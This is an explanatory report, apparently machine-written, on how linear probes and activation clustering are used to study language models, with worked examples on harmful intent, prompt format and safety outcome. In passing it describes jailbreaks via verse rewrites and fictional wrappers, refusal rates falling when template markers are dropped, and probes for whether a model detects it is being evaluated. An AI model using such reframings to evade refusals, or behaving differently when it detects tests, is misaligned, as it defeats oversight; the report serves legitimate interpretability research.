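# Prompt format or safety outcome: what linear probes and clustering of activations can show about a language model

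## What does it mean to ask whether a language model represents something?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next piece of text. Interpretability researchers study the numbers in between. One of their oldest tools is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from these numbers while the model stays unchanged. Another is clustering, in which an algorithm groups the numbers by how close they lie to one another and the researcher checks what each group has in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the popularity of probing to work in the mid-2010s that tested whether a classifier could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer. Researchers now ask similar questions about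 safety, such as whether the numbers can be used to tell that a request is harmful or that the model is about to comply with it.

Researchers often describe a positive result by saying that "the model represents harmfulness". This wording is imprecise because "represents" can stand for several claims, some much stronger than others, and "harmfulness" may be the wrong name for what the classifier detects. If most of the harmful prompts in the data were poems, a classifier that detected poems would also do well.

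### One prompt, followed through the model

A user might ask a language model, "How do I kill the lights in my room?" *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar prompt as an example of a harmless request with an alarming verb. The model's tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here it might produce ten, one for each of the nine words and one for the question mark. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and works only with vectors from then on.

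Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next as a series of additions. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block processes each position on its own. Each block computes a vector and adds it to the one already there, so that at every position (leaving out some rescaling)

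vector after this layer = vector after the previous layer + attention output + feed-forward output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing itself. The layers pass information to one another through it, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer of that model, the vector at any position is the sum of the embedding and two contributions from each layer, or 65 vectors in all.

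In this report, an activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. Other papers call it a "hidden state" or "representation". The ten-token prompt produces 320 activations in the 32-layer model, or about 1.3 million numbers, and a researcher fitting a probe usually picks one layer and one position. The model converts the final layer's vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

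Attention weights are a different set of numbers. Each attention block contains several heads working in parallel. For a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one. The weights sum to one, and the head copies in information from each position in proportion to its weight. A weight therefore records where information came from but not what it was, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are completely separable. This distinction matters for *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), which fitted probes to attention weights to test whether a model's internals separate verse from prose and safe answers from unsafe ones. The model, Qwen3-14B, has 40 layers with 40 heads each, and the researchers condensed all those weights into 72 numbers per prompt. A property missing from the 72 numbers could still be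 present in the residual stream, which they did not examine.

The choice of position also matters, because the property that determines which activations lie near each other can change within a few tokens of the same prompt. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so only the last position has access to the whole input, and most researchers take their activation there. But a chat model places the user's text inside a template that adds special markers after it, so "last" could mean the end of the request or the end of the template. At both positions, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model had refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it had accepted. They then compared these averages with the activations of harmful requests that the model had accepted. At the end of the request, these activations mostly lay closer to the harmful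 average. At the end of the template, they lay closer to the average for accepted harmless requests, although in one of the three models this pattern appeared only in the later layers.

### Format, harmful intent and safety outcome

Consider two requests. One person wants to know how to darken a bedroom, and another wants to read a sister's diary without her finding out. Each can put the request in prose or in verse. The bedroom request might become:

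*The lamp burns on, the hour is late;*
*how do I kill it? Sleep can't wait.*

That makes four prompts, and three properties to tell apart in them.

A prompt's format is its surface form, apart from what it asks for. Two of the four prompts are verse and two are prose, so a reader could sort them by line breaks and rhyme without working out what any of them asks for. Format also includes whether a prompt is multiple choice or chat, and whether it is a question or a command.

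A request has harmful intent if it seeks something harmful. The diary request does, in a small way, and the bedroom request does not, whether or not either is written in verse. Intent is also distinct from vocabulary, since a harmless request can use the verb "kill". Probes have trouble separating the two. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, on an independent set of prompts, probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

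Safety outcome is whether a particular judge rates a particular model's answer to the prompt as safe or unsafe. Reading the four prompts isn't enough to determine it for any of them, because a model has to answer first. The answer depends on the decoding rule, which is how the model selects each token from its probabilities. A model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer each time, while one that samples may refuse the diary request on one run and help with it on another. The label also depends on the judge, which in most recent work is another language model.

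*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts this into notation. For a prompt *x*, *H(x)* is harmful intent and *Y<sub>m</sub>(x)* is the outcome. Unlike *H(x)*, the outcome has a subscript, *m*, which names the model that gave the answer. A third variable, *W(x)*, is the presence of a wrapper, which is text placed around a request that changes its framing but leaves the request in place. For example, a paragraph could introduce the diary question as part of a novel. A verse rewriting goes further than a wrapper because it replaces the words of the request.

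A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the models sometimes refuse harmless ones as well. A jailbreak rewords or adds to a harmful request in a way that gets a model to comply when it would otherwise have refused. Refusal and safety outcome overlap, but they are different measurements. Zhao and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a safe reply to a harmful question that is merely vague and useless does not count as one. The outcome can also change while the request stays the same. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template's markers after the user's text, one model, Llama3-Instruct-8B, refused 58.9% of a set of harmful requests, down from 96.0%.

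In ordinary data, the three properties are correlated. Models refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, and collections of harmful prompts tend to differ in style from collections of harmless ones. A classifier trained on such data can score well by detecting any one of the three, and we can't tell which from its score.

### What a score counts

Suppose a model answers ten prompts, and a judge labels two of the answers unsafe and eight safe. A probe gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score predicts an unsafe answer.

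| Outcome | Probe scores |
|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 prompts) | 0.9, 0.4 |
| Safe (8 prompts) | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |

Accuracy is the share of prompts that the classifier labels correctly at a given threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels three prompts unsafe, those scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, but only the first is actually unsafe. It also misses the unsafe prompt scored 0.4. Seven of the ten labels are correct, so accuracy is 70%. This is below the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the more common class. Here, labelling every prompt safe gives 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases the probe's accuracy to 90%, although its scores are unchanged.

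AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here an unsafe prompt) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Two unsafe and eight safe prompts make 16 pairs. The unsafe prompt at 0.9 scores higher than all eight safe ones. The unsafe prompt at 0.4 scores higher than five, lower than two and the same as one. The AUROC is therefore 13.5/16, or 0.84. The rule that always says "safe" gives every prompt the same score, so all 16 pairs tie and its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. The probe therefore ranks the prompts usefully, and its accuracy fell below the baseline's because of the threshold.

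Both measures matter with real data. Of the 1,197 prose prompts that Sorokoletova and colleagues gave to Qwen3-14B, 1,072 drew a safe answer, so a classifier that always predicted "safe" would have been right 89.6% of the time. They subsampled the safe class to correct for this imbalance. AUROC can also fall below 0.5, which means the score tends to rank cases in the wrong order. Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful requests in wrappers, of which 27 drew a harmful answer and 73 did not, and ranked them by a score trained to detect harmful intent. The AUROC for outcome was 0.220, so in roughly four out of five pairs of one successful and one failed attack, the successful attack had the lower score. A result that far below chance is informative, because reversing the score would give a fair predictor of the outcome.

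Neither measure identifies the property behind the score. Sorokoletova and colleagues also ran 1,200 verse prompts, rewritten from the prose ones, and 563 of those drew unsafe answers, against 125 in prose. A detector that gives every poem a 1 and every prose prompt a 0 contains no information about safety beyond the format, yet those counts imply that it would reach an AUROC of about 0.72 for safety outcome on the two sets combined. A study that pooled the sets and reported that score as a safety signal would be reporting a difference in format. Sorokoletova and colleagues avoided this by fitting separate safety probes within verse and within prose.

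### Three claims behind one word

In the weakest sense, a language model represents a property if a trained probe can predict that property from the model's activations. The probe's score on prompts it did not see in training is evidence of this if it beats the baseline and no other property explains it. Barez and colleagues stress that little follows from a good score. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may have found something that merely correlates with the label. They also warn that a low score does not show that the property is absent, because a more flexible classifier might have recovered it.

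A stronger claim is that the property stands out without labels. A probe can search thousands of dimensions for one faint direction that happens to separate the classes, whereas a clustering algorithm has no labels and tends to follow the largest differences among the activations. To support the stronger claim, groups formed without labels must match the property, and match it better than they match the format. A property can be readable by a probe without being prominent in this sense. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined five categories of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's text. A linear classifier could tell the categories apart at every layer, yet a measure of the overall arrangement of the activations changed only at certain layers, and hardly changed at all for safety instructions. The paper infers that the model does not deeply act on safety instructions,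 but the measurement does not establish this, since a small shift in the activations may be enough to change an answer.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the property, so that changing the encoded information changes what the model does. Barez and colleagues require a "feature" to be causally relevant to a concept as well as predictive of it. Only an intervention during a run can support this claim, and probe scores are a poor substitute. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke activations into component features and compared the features that weighed most in a probe for truth with those to which the model's True-or-False answer was most sensitive. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%.

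These claims increase in strength, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A model may use a property that no clustering would find, because later layers can depend on a small component of the activation even when other differences are larger. Clear clusters may also reflect a difference that has no effect on the answer. A probe score, a clustering and an intervention therefore provide separate evidence, and a good result on one cannot replace a missing result on another.

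## How is a linear probe built, and what does its accuracy measure?

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Alain and Bengio (2016) gave such classifiers the name "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and fitted them to the layers of image-recognition networks. Fitting a probe is routine, and mistakes are more likely in the choices made before and after it.

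Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe can predict harmful intent from the activations of a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. She has 300 requests, half of them harmful, and writes each one in prose and in verse, which makes 600 prompts.

### From prompts to a table of numbers

She runs the model on every prompt and saves one activation from each, which gives a table with 600 rows and 4,096 columns. She has to choose a layer and a token position. Many researchers use the last token. Others pool, usually by averaging the activations over all the prompt's tokens. Every token then counts equally, so if a short request has a long wrapper around it, most of the average comes from the wrapper's tokens.

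Even smaller details can change the result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect from a model's activations whether it distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Published descriptions of the method did not specify which layers to include, whether to drop whitespace tokens before averaging, or which newline convention the prompt file followed. Noël ran 12 versions consistent with these descriptions. The differences among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, the largest share of any factor in the design and more than ten times the share due to the choice of model.

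Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best score, which is high partly by luck. With 60 harmful and 60 harmless test prompts, a probe whose output is unrelated to harmfulness has an AUROC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of 32 such AUROCs would average about 0.61 if they were independent. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers hold similar activations. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another.

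In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used the same test set to choose a probe and to report its performance. They built 480 probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one from each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, and selected the best layer for each dataset by AUROC on that test set. Their preferred probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions at the same layer and 0.584 for a rule based on prompt length, so selection can hardly explain the whole result. The 0.816 is still likely to be somewhat too high, and their tests on other datasets are better evidence.

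Before fitting the probe, most researchers standardise the table by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Some columns vary far more than others, so without this step the penalties described below would affect them unevenly. The means and standard deviations should come from the training prompts alone, because the test prompts must play no part in building the probe.

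### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression is the usual way to choose the weights. For an activation *h* with *d* numbers, the probe computes

*z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>d</sub>h<sub>d</sub>* + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The *w*s are the weights and *b* is an offset. The second line converts *z* into *p*, a number between 0 and 1 that is the predicted probability that the request is harmful. A threshold of *p* = 0.5 corresponds to *z* = 0. The activations for which *z* = 0 form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. The probe predicts "harmful" on one side of it and "harmless" on the other.

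The loss for one prompt is −log *p* if the request is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. A harmful prompt to which the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and one to which it assigns 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise the average loss plus a penalty on large weights, which is known as regularisation:

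L2 (ridge): average loss + λ(*w*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *w<sub>d</sub>*²)

L1 (lasso): average loss + λ(|*w*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*w<sub>d</sub>*|)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. An L2 penalty shrinks all the weights and tends to spread weight across columns that carry similar information. An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of columns. When two columns are strongly correlated, the fit may keep either one, so the list may not show where the model stores the property.

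If some hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, a fit without a penalty has no best solution, because doubling all the weights of that hyperplane always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction converges. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) relies on a known result that gradient descent, the standard fitting method, tends in this case towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That direction may not correspond to the property of interest. In one case that the paper works through, the classifier relies on shortcuts that agree with the label throughout the training data, and it gets every case wrong once those shortcuts are reversed. A penalty keeps the weights finite, but it doesn't ensure that the fit picks out the intended property when two properties are correlated.

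A difference-of-means direction needs no such fitting. The researcher subtracts the average activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones and uses the difference as the weights. A prompt's score is the weighted sum of its activation values. Nguyen and colleagues computed this score at every token, averaged it over the prompt, and chose the threshold that maximised the share of positives flagged plus the share of negatives not flagged.

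The difference-of-means recipe has no λ to tune, but it ignores how much each column varies within a class. For example, suppose two columns are independent. In the first, the class means are 1 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 0.5. In the second, the means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 10. The difference of means gives the second column twice the weight of the first, which adds so much noise that the AUROC would be about 0.57, against 0.92 for the first column alone, if the values follow a bell curve. Logistic regression would rely mainly on the first column. Standardising the columns fixes this example, but it doesn't help when several columns share the same noise. A weak difference-of-means score is therefore poor evidence that a property is missing.

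### Folds, balance and held-out prompts

To get a fair score, the researcher tests the probe on prompts that were not used to fit it. In five-fold cross-validation, she divides the data into five parts, fits the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. She chooses λ, the layer and the threshold using only the four training parts.

If she assigns the 600 prompts to folds at random, the prose version of the request about the sister's diary will often be in the training set and the verse version in the test set. A probe that has learned to associate diaries with harm can then classify the test prompt correctly without any general signal for harm. Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all versions of a request in one fold, so each fold here holds both versions of 60 requests, or 120 prompts. The same rule applies to paraphrases,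 translations and prompts generated from one template.

Classes also need balancing when one is much more common. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which probes for fabricated references, discards examples of the larger class within each training and test set until the two classes are equal, so that always guessing the same class gives only 50% accuracy. Researchers who can't spare the data give the rarer class more weight in the loss instead. Balancing does not remove a confound, which is another property, such as format, that varies with the label.

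### Why a perfect score on the training data is empty

The probe in the example has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight per column plus the offset. If the researcher wants *z* to be exactly +1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one, each prompt contributes one linear equation, giving 600 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Such a system has a solution if the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. This is true for any choice of labels, so even if she labeled the prompts by tossing a coin, some hyperplane would separate the two groups without error.

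In *d* dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points in general position. With *d* + 2 points, there is at least one labelling it cannot fit. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, give the same limit as a "VC dimension" of *d* + 1 for linear classifiers. They also bound how well such classifiers can match random labels on average. For *N* normally distributed points and weights of limited size, the bound grows with √(*d*/*N*), so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

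A probe can still fit most possible labellings when the number of points is somewhat above the limit of *d* + 1. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) draws on Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem, which gives the number of labellings a hyperplane can realise. In 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane with an offset can separate half of all possible labellings of 8,194 points, and nearly all labellings of noticeably fewer points.

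In practice, activations are often linearly separable, although they are not random points and no classifier can correctly label two identical activations that have different labels. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each, and a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. *RAPTOR* treats this result as a rough diagnostic because some of the fits did not converge.

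The difference of means protects less against overfitting than its simplicity suggests. If the 4,096 columns were independent noise and the labels were random, two classes of 300 prompts each would still lie about five standard deviations apart along the direction computed from them. This happens because each prompt contributes slightly to the average of its own class, and these contributions add up over thousands of columns. The separation would vanish on new prompts, which did not contribute to either average.

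Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs might overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless, and they suggested reducing the number of inputs. Testing the probe on held-out data addresses overfitting more directly, but a high held-out score raises a different problem, which researchers worked on for the next several years.

### From thermometers to control tasks

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block they measured to 31% after the last, even though training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable. However, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, passing the images through untrained layers cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow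 Nonlinear Networks* (2025) similarly found that, on synthetic data, features from randomly initialised layers already gave perfect linear-probe accuracy. A probe's high accuracy can therefore come partly from the input and the probe itself, and need not reflect anything the network learned in training.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to do part-of-speech tagging, which means labeling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. A probe can do well at this without any grammatical information. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe can learn that "walk" is usually a verb and ignore the word's role in the sentence.

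To see how much a probe could achieve by such memorising, Hewitt and Liang assigned a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and relabelled the whole corpus with these tags. If "lamp" was assigned tag 17, every "lamp" in the training and test sentences carried tag 17. The tags have no grammatical meaning, but a probe that can identify words and remember their tags will still succeed on new sentences. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

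| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically tied on the real task, but their control scores show that the large non-linear probe could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words, while the linear probe had less capacity to do so. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a classifier by randomly blanking its inputs during training, did not reliably help. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would explain its slightly higher accuracy even if it encodes grammar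 no better. They conclude that a probe's results depend on its own capacity as well as on the representations it is given.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that a lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise badly. They saw no reason to penalise memorising, since it is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe itself could learn the control tags. Its method elicits the tags by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier, yet it scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. A control tag depends only on the word's identity, and the activations carry that information.

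### Random labels on whole prompts

The idea behind a control task is easy to lose in safety research, where researchers label whole prompts. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, which leaves out that a word keeps the same random label each time it recurs. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their control tasks from tasks that give every example a separate random label and so have no structure to learn.

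In the running example, shuffling the labels among the 600 prompts gives each prompt a random label, so the training data contains no information about the test labels. A powerful probe and a weak one can both fit the training prompts, but both should score 50% on the test prompts. Subtracting this control score from the real one therefore only subtracts chance, and doesn't show how much of the real score could have come from memorising.

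Shuffling the labels can reveal leaks. If the whole procedure, run on shuffled labels, scores clearly above chance on held-out prompts, then information about the test labels has reached the fit, perhaps because the researcher picked the layer with the best test score. But if each prompt gets its own random label, the prose and verse versions of the diary request usually no longer share a label, and a leak between them goes unnoticed. Giving both versions the same random label exposes this leak, because the score then rises above chance when prompts are assigned to folds at random and returns to chance when both versions are kept in the same fold.

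A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's needs a category that recurs across examples, as words do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position as that category. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. A second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they detected more than position. With safety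 data, the recurring category might be the template or the source dataset.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argued against comparing probes by accuracy, because it ignores the effort needed to achieve it. They proposed measuring the fewest bits Alice needs to send the labels to Bob, when both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. If the probe assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.014 bits at 99%. Bob also needs the probe itself, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer.

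They estimated this total, the description length, in two ways. The variational code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The online code sends the labels in blocks. Alice and Bob use a uniform guess for the first 0.1% of the data, train a probe on what Bob has received, use it to encode the next block, and repeat with a probe trained on everything sent so far. If the pattern is easy to learn, the probe becomes accurate early and the later blocks take few bits to send.

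Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a non-linear probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the meaningless control tags. That difference looks modest, but the variational code was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control tags. On ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on the control tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code, at 163 kilobits against 267. The online code gave similar results, and the conclusions held across ten probe sizes and shapes, so researchers did not have to search for a suitably selective probe first.

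Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that description length still depends on the choice of probe, model and datasets. A confound can also produce a short code. For example, if every harmful prompt were a poem, the rule "verse means harmful" would take very few bits to send.

### Can an activation contain more than the prompt?

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the data-processing inequality states that no computation on a text can increase the information it carries about a label. Writing *T* for the label, *S* for the sentence and *R* for the model's activations,

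*I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*).

If different prompts always produce different activations, no information is lost, so the activations contain exactly as much about harmful intent as the prompt does. This is true of any model, however well or badly it was trained. On this view, a perfect probe would only tell us about language, not the model.

The same reasoning implies that one should use the most accurate probe available, even if it is complex. A probe's average loss on new data gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues used this approach in 11 languages to compare the activations of BERT, another early language model, with fastText, which assigns each word the same vector in every context. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT's estimated mutual information was higher than fastText's in only five languages. For a harder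 grammatical task, it was higher in all 11, but by at most 12%.

They conceded that activations might make information easier to extract, although they did not try to define "easier". Alain and Bengio had already made a similar point by comparing a picture of a lion with the same file written out in hexadecimal. The hexadecimal version contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

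Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied the missing definition. They fix a family of allowed predictors, 𝒱, such as all linear classifiers, and define usable information as

*I*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y* | *X*).

The first term is the lowest average loss any member of the family can achieve without *X* as input, and the second is the lowest with *X* as input. With two balanced classes, the first term is 1 bit. If the best linear classifier on the activations has an average loss of 0.3 bits, the activations hold 0.7 bits of linearly usable information about the label.

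Computation can increase the amount of information a reader can use. An encrypted message contains as much information in the classical sense as the plain text, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of it. A language model may likewise make a property of the prompt readable by a linear classifier at layer 20, even if no linear classifier could read it from the raw tokens. This answers the objection that probing is pointless, but it also makes every result relative to a chosen family of classifiers. In a footnote, Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged the work as a possible exception to their statement that nobody had yet defined ease of extraction precisely.

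Belinkov's review brought these disputes into one framework, in which a probe's performance is a function of the probe, the data used to train and test it, the model, and the model's training data. A score such as 87.8 can be judged high or low only against a point of comparison. The review also narrowed some of the disagreements. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed replacing control tasks with "control functions", which remove information such as context from the activations. Belinkov cites *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) for the finding that control tasks and control functions give almost equivalent criteria. He notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

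### Linear and non-linear readers

A linear probe cannot read every property that an activation contains. Suppose a contrived model complies with harmless prose and harmful verse but refuses harmful prose and harmless verse. One number in its activation records whether the prompt is verse, and another records whether it is harmful. Neither number predicts compliance by itself, and no weighted sum of the two separates compliance from refusal. The best linear rule gets three of the four groups right, and its AUROC is 0.5. A small non-linear classifier would get all four right, and so would a linear one if the model had computed a third number that recorded the combination. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation contains a lot of information about a label, but a simple classifier can use little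 of it because the encoding is highly non-linear.

Researchers often fit both a linear and a non-linear probe. If the non-linear probe does better on held-out data, the linear probe could not extract some of the information. Hewitt and Liang saw this when they trained probes to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. A simple bilinear probe reached 89.0% accuracy, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. For parts of speech, the gain was 0.1 percentage points.

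A tie like the second one shows that this non-linear classifier, with this much training data, found nothing useful that the linear one had missed. This is consistent with a linear encoding but doesn't prove one. With 480 training prompts and thousands of columns, a flexible classifier may lack the data to find a curved boundary that exists, and one with a different design might find it. If both classifiers score at chance, the label may be absent from the activations or encoded in a way neither can detect. If both score well, they may be relying on the same confound, since prompt format can be encoded just as linearly as harm.

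*Where Fake Citations Are Made* defends the linear probe by arguing that it tests a stronger claim, that the property is linearly separable as well as present. That is a fair reason to value a linear probe's success on held-out data.

### The claim that a held-out score supports

Suppose the researcher follows every step and her probe correctly labels 90% of the 120 prompts in one test fold. The standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, and it would be larger if the probe tends to get both versions of a request right or both wrong. Her result supports the claim that logistic regression with an L2 penalty, applied to the last-token activation at layer 20 of this model, predicts the harmfulness label of new requests from these sources about 90% of the time.

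Each part of that sentence limits the claim. "Logistic regression with an L2 penalty" specifies the probe, and a different probe might extract more or less information. "The last-token activation at layer 20" specifies the representation, so the score doesn't directly measure other layers and positions, or the model as a whole. "New requests from these sources" specifies the data distribution. In her data, harmful and harmless requests appear equally often in verse and in prose, so format alone cannot produce the 90% accuracy, although topic or vocabulary still could. If she collects harmless requests full of alarming verbs, or takes her harmful ones from another dataset, she changes the distribution and needs a new test.

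## What does clustering of activations reveal, and what does it hide?

A researcher must choose a property before training a probe, because the probe needs labels for it. Clustering needs no labels, so it can reveal a property that nobody thought to look for. But clusters tend to follow the largest differences among the activations, so they can miss a property that a probe would easily detect.

### Two properties in one set of activations

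Suppose she has 600 prompts, 300 in verse and 300 in prose, and half of each group drew an unsafe answer. For simplicity, each activation has only two numbers. One depends on format and averages +5 for verse and −5 for prose. The other depends on the safety outcome and averages +2 for unsafe and −2 for safe. Both also include random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On a graph, the activations form four round clouds of 150 points each, with a wide gap between verse and prose and a narrower one between safe and unsafe.

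Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. After the overall mean is subtracted, the first principal component is the vector *v* of length 1 for which the weighted sum *v*·*h* has the greatest variance. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. In the example, the variance is 5² + 1 = 26 along the format axis and 2² + 1 = 5 along the outcome axis. Format and outcome are unrelated in these data, so the components line up with the two axes. The first component, format, accounts for 26/31, or 84%, of the variance. It separates verse from prose but leaves safe and unsafe answers completely mixed.

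*K*-means divides the activations into a number of clusters, *k*, that the researcher chooses. It tries to minimise the sum of squared distances between each activation and the mean of its cluster,

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖*h<sub>i</sub>* − *μ*<sub>*c*(*i*)</sub>‖²,

where *c*(*i*) is the cluster that contains prompt *i*. The algorithm starts from *k* centres, often randomly chosen activations, and assigns every activation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its members and repeats both steps until no assignment changes. No step can increase the sum, but the procedure may stop at a poor grouping, so researchers run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

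With two clusters, splitting by format leaves an average squared distance of about 6 between each point and its cluster's center, of which 1 comes from the format axis and 5 from the outcome axis. Splitting by outcome leaves about 27, because all the variance along the format axis remains. The best two clusters are therefore verse and prose.

Ward's method builds clusters from the bottom up. Every activation starts as its own cluster, and at each step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the same sum of squares. Merging clusters *A* and *B*, with *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* members, adds

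*n<sub>A</sub>n<sub>B</sub>* / (*n<sub>A</sub>* + *n<sub>B</sub>*) × ‖*μ<sub>A</sub>* − *μ<sub>B</sub>*‖².

Ward's method produces a tree, which the researcher can cut at any number of clusters. Once the four clouds have formed, merging the safe and unsafe clouds of one format adds about 75 × 16 = 1,200, while merging the verse and prose clouds with the same outcome adds about 75 × 100 = 7,500. The method therefore merges safe with unsafe within each format first and joins the two formats last.

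All three methods pick out format, but outcome is also easy to read from the activations. A linear probe trained on the outcome labels can ignore the format axis and put its threshold at zero on the outcome axis. It is then wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is about 97.7%. Clusters show what varies most in the activations, which is only part of what the activations encode.

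### Scoring a clustering against labels

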